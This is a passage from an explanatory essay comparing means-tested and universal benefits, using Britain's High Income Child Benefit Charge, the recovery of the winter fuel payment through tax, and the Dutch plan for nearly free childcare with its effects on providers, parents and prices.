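| £2,600 | £40 | £100 | £60 | £40 |
| £4,000 | £0 | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| Total | £140 | £300 | £160 | £140 |

Each family ends up with the same amount under both versions, and the middle-income family has the same incentive to work, since it loses 10p of each extra pound it earns either way. The government's accounts look different because it spends £300 under the universal version instead of £140. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, an American think tank, has argued that the universal version is cheaper, since the net transfers are the same and a tax costs less to administer than a means test.

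AEI's *It Really Is More Expensive to Give Everyone $1* (2023) accepts that the net incomes match but objects that the government could have spent the extra £160 of tax on something else. In this example, the government could keep the means test, collect the new tax as well and give the poorest family £260. The middle family would then be £20 worse off than with no programme at all, and the richest would be £100 worse off. This is a different policy with different losers, but the objection is reasonable if voters limit how much tax they will accept. If they care only about their net income, the higher spending figure matters much less.

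The match also holds only if everyone entitled to the means-tested payment claims it and the tax covers the same income over the same period as the means test. An income tax cannot easily reproduce Universal Credit's £16,000 savings limit, because it does not normally count savings themselves. It also cannot reproduce a test of household income unless the tax authority knows who lives with whom.

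Britain's High Income Child Benefit Charge, which began in 2013, shows why that last condition is awkward. Since April 2024 a family has repaid 1% of its Child Benefit for every £200 of the higher earner's income above £60,000, and all of it at £80,000 or more. A family with two children whose higher earner makes £70,000 repays half of its Child Benefit of about £2,340 a year. HMRC already has most of the income figures, so families do not have to report their earnings to a benefits office every month.

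But British income tax generally treats people as individuals, whereas the charge depends on whether the claimant has a partner and which of them earns more. The partner question from Programme B therefore arises again in the tax system. Basing the charge on the higher income alone avoids adding the two incomes together, but it is less fair. A couple earning £59,000 each keep all their Child Benefit, while a family with a single £80,000 salary keeps none. In 2024 the government dropped a plan to base the charge on household income.

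Collecting the charge has also created work. For years, people who owed it had to file a tax return even if their employer already deducted all their other tax. Some did not know about the charge and later received bills for several years at once. Courts held that HMRC had used the wrong legal power to bill one of them, Jason Wilkes, and in 2022 Parliament changed the law retrospectively so that most similar bills would stand. Since 2025 employees have been able to pay through their tax code instead, which removes much of the paperwork, but the charge still requires information about partners.

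Families can avoid the charge by declining the payments. Unless they still fill in the claim form, a parent who stays at home may miss credits towards the State Pension and not find out until they retire. Many families have not filled it in, and HMRC's estimates of Child Benefit take-up have fallen from about 97% before the charge to roughly 90%. A check that concerns only higher earners has thus made a nearly universal programme less complete.

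The winter fuel payment is a stronger argument for recovery through tax. In 2024 the government restricted it to pensioners receiving Pension Credit or certain other means-tested benefits, so poor pensioners who had never claimed those benefits missed out. The following year, it restored the payment to nearly all pensioners in England and Wales. HMRC now recovers it from those with taxable incomes above £35,000, mostly by adjusting their tax codes. HMRC assesses each pensioner's income individually, so it does not need to know about a partner.

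The drawback of this simplicity is that someone at the threshold can lose the whole payment over £1 of extra income. However, errors at the threshold involve only a few hundred pounds, and a pensioner who does not understand the rules still gets the money. Recovering the payment through tax seems to save the most work when the tax authority already holds every fact it needs. An auditor should still examine the payment and the tax together. Otherwise, the benefit's error rate could fall simply because mistakes about income had moved into the tax authority's figures.

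### The Dutch plan for nearly free childcare

The Netherlands plans to abolish the income test in its childcare benefit without a matching tax on the families who gain. The current benefit is an advance based on estimates. It depends on whether both parents work, their income, the hours and type of care, and the hourly price, and parents have to report any changes. The draft memorandum describes a low-income parent with two children who receives over €2,750 a month in provisional payments, or 142% of their net wage, and owes the childcare provider even more.

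In 2023 these advances were too high for about 135,000 households, about 20% of recipients. About 30,000 had to repay more than €1,000. Before these repayments, the government had already softened the rules, and the benefits service had begun using providers' monthly data to warn parents about mistakes. Since August 2025 the service has also adjusted some advances itself when it has better information about income.

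Paying providers directly would not have been enough to spare parents repayment demands. The government worked on such a plan between 2014 and 2018, but it would have kept the income test and left parents largely responsible for the accuracy of the state's contribution. Internetconsultatie.nl's memorandum concludes that the system itself has to change.

Under the current bill, the government would pay providers a subsidy for the hours that parents contract, at the same rate for all working parents. If a check showed that a parent no longer qualified, the subsidy would stop, but the parent would not have to repay anything. Providers would report changes in hours and prices. The rate was to be 96% of the cost, up to a maximum hourly price, but Dagblad010's *Eigen bijdrage ouders bijna gratis kinderopvang 2029 iets hoger* (2026) reports that the government lowered it to 95.6% in September because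 running and supervising the system would cost more than expected.

That change raises the parents' share from 4% to 4.4% of the covered cost. The government would still pay for the reform mostly through higher spending, which would reach a total of about €9 billion a year. Aartsen (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Moinat*, puts spending on the present benefit at €5.4 billion in 2025, up from €1.6 billion in 2015. Some of the rise to €9 billion would probably happen without the reform. Ministers put the permanent extra investment at about €3 billion a year in a letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, *Kinderopvang*, 2025).

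As of December 2026, the plan is not law. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and also hears appeals, published its *Advies over de Wet financiering kinderopvang* (2026) on 9 November. It supported direct payment but asked the government to deal with several problems before submitting the bill to the House of Representatives. Both chambers would then have to approve the bill. The planned start is 1 January 2029, four years later than the date in Eurydice's *National reforms in early childhood education and care* (2024). More than thirty organisations, including the public education association VOO, have urged the government not to delay the start again.

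### Policing providers instead of parents

The reform would remove household income from the calculation but require much closer checks on providers. A provider could collect public money for hours nobody had contracted. Parents would lose nothing, so they would have less reason to complain. The Council of State asked for effective measures against fraud and waste, and found that the bill left open several questions about supervision and enforcement. It also doubted that one year of practical testing would be enough, since problems found in that year might require changes to the law.

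European state aid rules would give supervisors another task. The government plans to designate childcare as a service of general economic interest, which would let it subsidise a provider's net costs plus a reasonable return. Providers would have to give back anything above that. Supervisors would have to decide which costs belonged to childcare and what return was reasonable. The reform would replace a fixed income test for parents with something closer to a standard for firms, which requires judgement. Ministers intend to commission outside research on the reasonable return, which could turn part of that standard into a number.

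Providers would also come under the law that limits senior managers' pay in publicly funded bodies. Eurydice's *Netherlands* (2026) says childminders would be exempt from the state-aid rules. That would spare small operators some paperwork, but supervisors would need to apply different rules to different kinds of provider.

This could still be a worthwhile trade-off. There are far fewer providers than parents, they keep professional accounts, and a repayment demand is less likely to leave a family unable to pay its rent. But the higher estimate for running and supervising the scheme suggests that a simpler rule for families may not make the whole programme simpler.

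### The remaining work condition

Parents would still have to work or study, but one hour would be enough, according to *Motie van het lid Ceulemans* (Ceulemans, 2026). The motion, tabled in October, argues that this condition hardly distinguishes parents who work a little from those who work more, although the reform aims to encourage work. It calls on the government to explore a stricter condition linked to the hours actually worked.

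Such a condition would require the Netherlands to use parents' working hours again, so someone would have to track overtime, irregular shifts and self-employed parents' working weeks. Since 2023, the amount of the childcare benefit has not depended directly on those hours. According to Internetconsultatie.nl's memorandum, that change reduced complexity and repayments.

Even the easy condition requires officials to decide what counts as work or study. A decree for 2027, 1848.nl's *Ontwerpbesluit tot wijziging van het Besluit kinderopvangtoeslag* (2026), adds doctoral candidates to the groups that can receive the existing childcare benefit, even as the government prepares to abolish that benefit.

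Others want to loosen the condition or remove it. The Council of State thinks the government should reconsider it because childcare policy is also supposed to help young children develop. In Leiden University's *Will free childcare for working parents help the right people?*, the economist Egbert Jongen points to international research showing that childcare particularly benefits children from disadvantaged families. A child whose parents have no job may therefore have much to gain from a place but not qualify for the subsidy. Removing the condition would help that child and simplify the check, but it would also increase demand for places that are already scarce.

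### Who could lose from nearly free childcare

The Council of State expects demand to rise by 23% and sees risks for parents with the lowest incomes. Many of them already receive the maximum rate, so they have little to gain from extending it to everyone. They could lose if providers raised their prices above the maximum the government subsidises.

Suppose the maximum is €11 an hour and a provider that now charges €11 raises its price to €12 after the reform. A low-income parent whose benefit covers 96% currently pays 44 cents an hour. Under the new system, they would pay 4.4% of €11 plus the whole extra euro, or about €1.48. A better-off parent whose benefit now covers half the cost would also pay about €1.48, down from €5.50. Over 1,000 hours of care, the low-income family would pay about €1,040 more and the better-off family about €4,020 less.

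The Utrecht economist Janneke Plantenga warned members of parliament about this when the government still planned to start in 2025. In Utrecht University's *House of Representatives asks UU researchers for advice on childcare allowance*, she argued that higher prices would barely reduce demand from families whose own costs had fallen sharply. Those families might also buy an extra day or two of care each week, leaving fewer places for others. She recommended that the government regulate prices. Her colleague Thomas van Huizen suggested giving every child aged two and over 16 hours of care a week, whether or not their parents work. That would be more universal than the government's plan and limit how many subsidised hours better-off families could take.

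The warnings describe a risk, and ministers point out that the childcare market has coped with growing demand before. The government is raising the present benefit gradually until 2029 so that it can watch prices and waiting lists. Dagblad010 reports that parents earning less than €72,000 are due to receive the maximum rate in 2027. Much of the gain from the final step should therefore go to families who earn more. The government has also studied direct limits on price increases. These would protect low-income parents only if supervisors could set them high enough for providers to stay in business and low enough to prevent excessive charges, which is harder because costs differ between cities and rural areas.

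Ministers also want to let municipalities pay the parents' share for a wider range of vulnerable groups, and have set aside extra money for this. They acknowledge in their Eerste Kamer letter that municipalities might treat similar families differently. A parent who could not afford the extra €1,040 might then have to ask the local council for help, and the council would have to decide whether the family was vulnerable enough to qualify.
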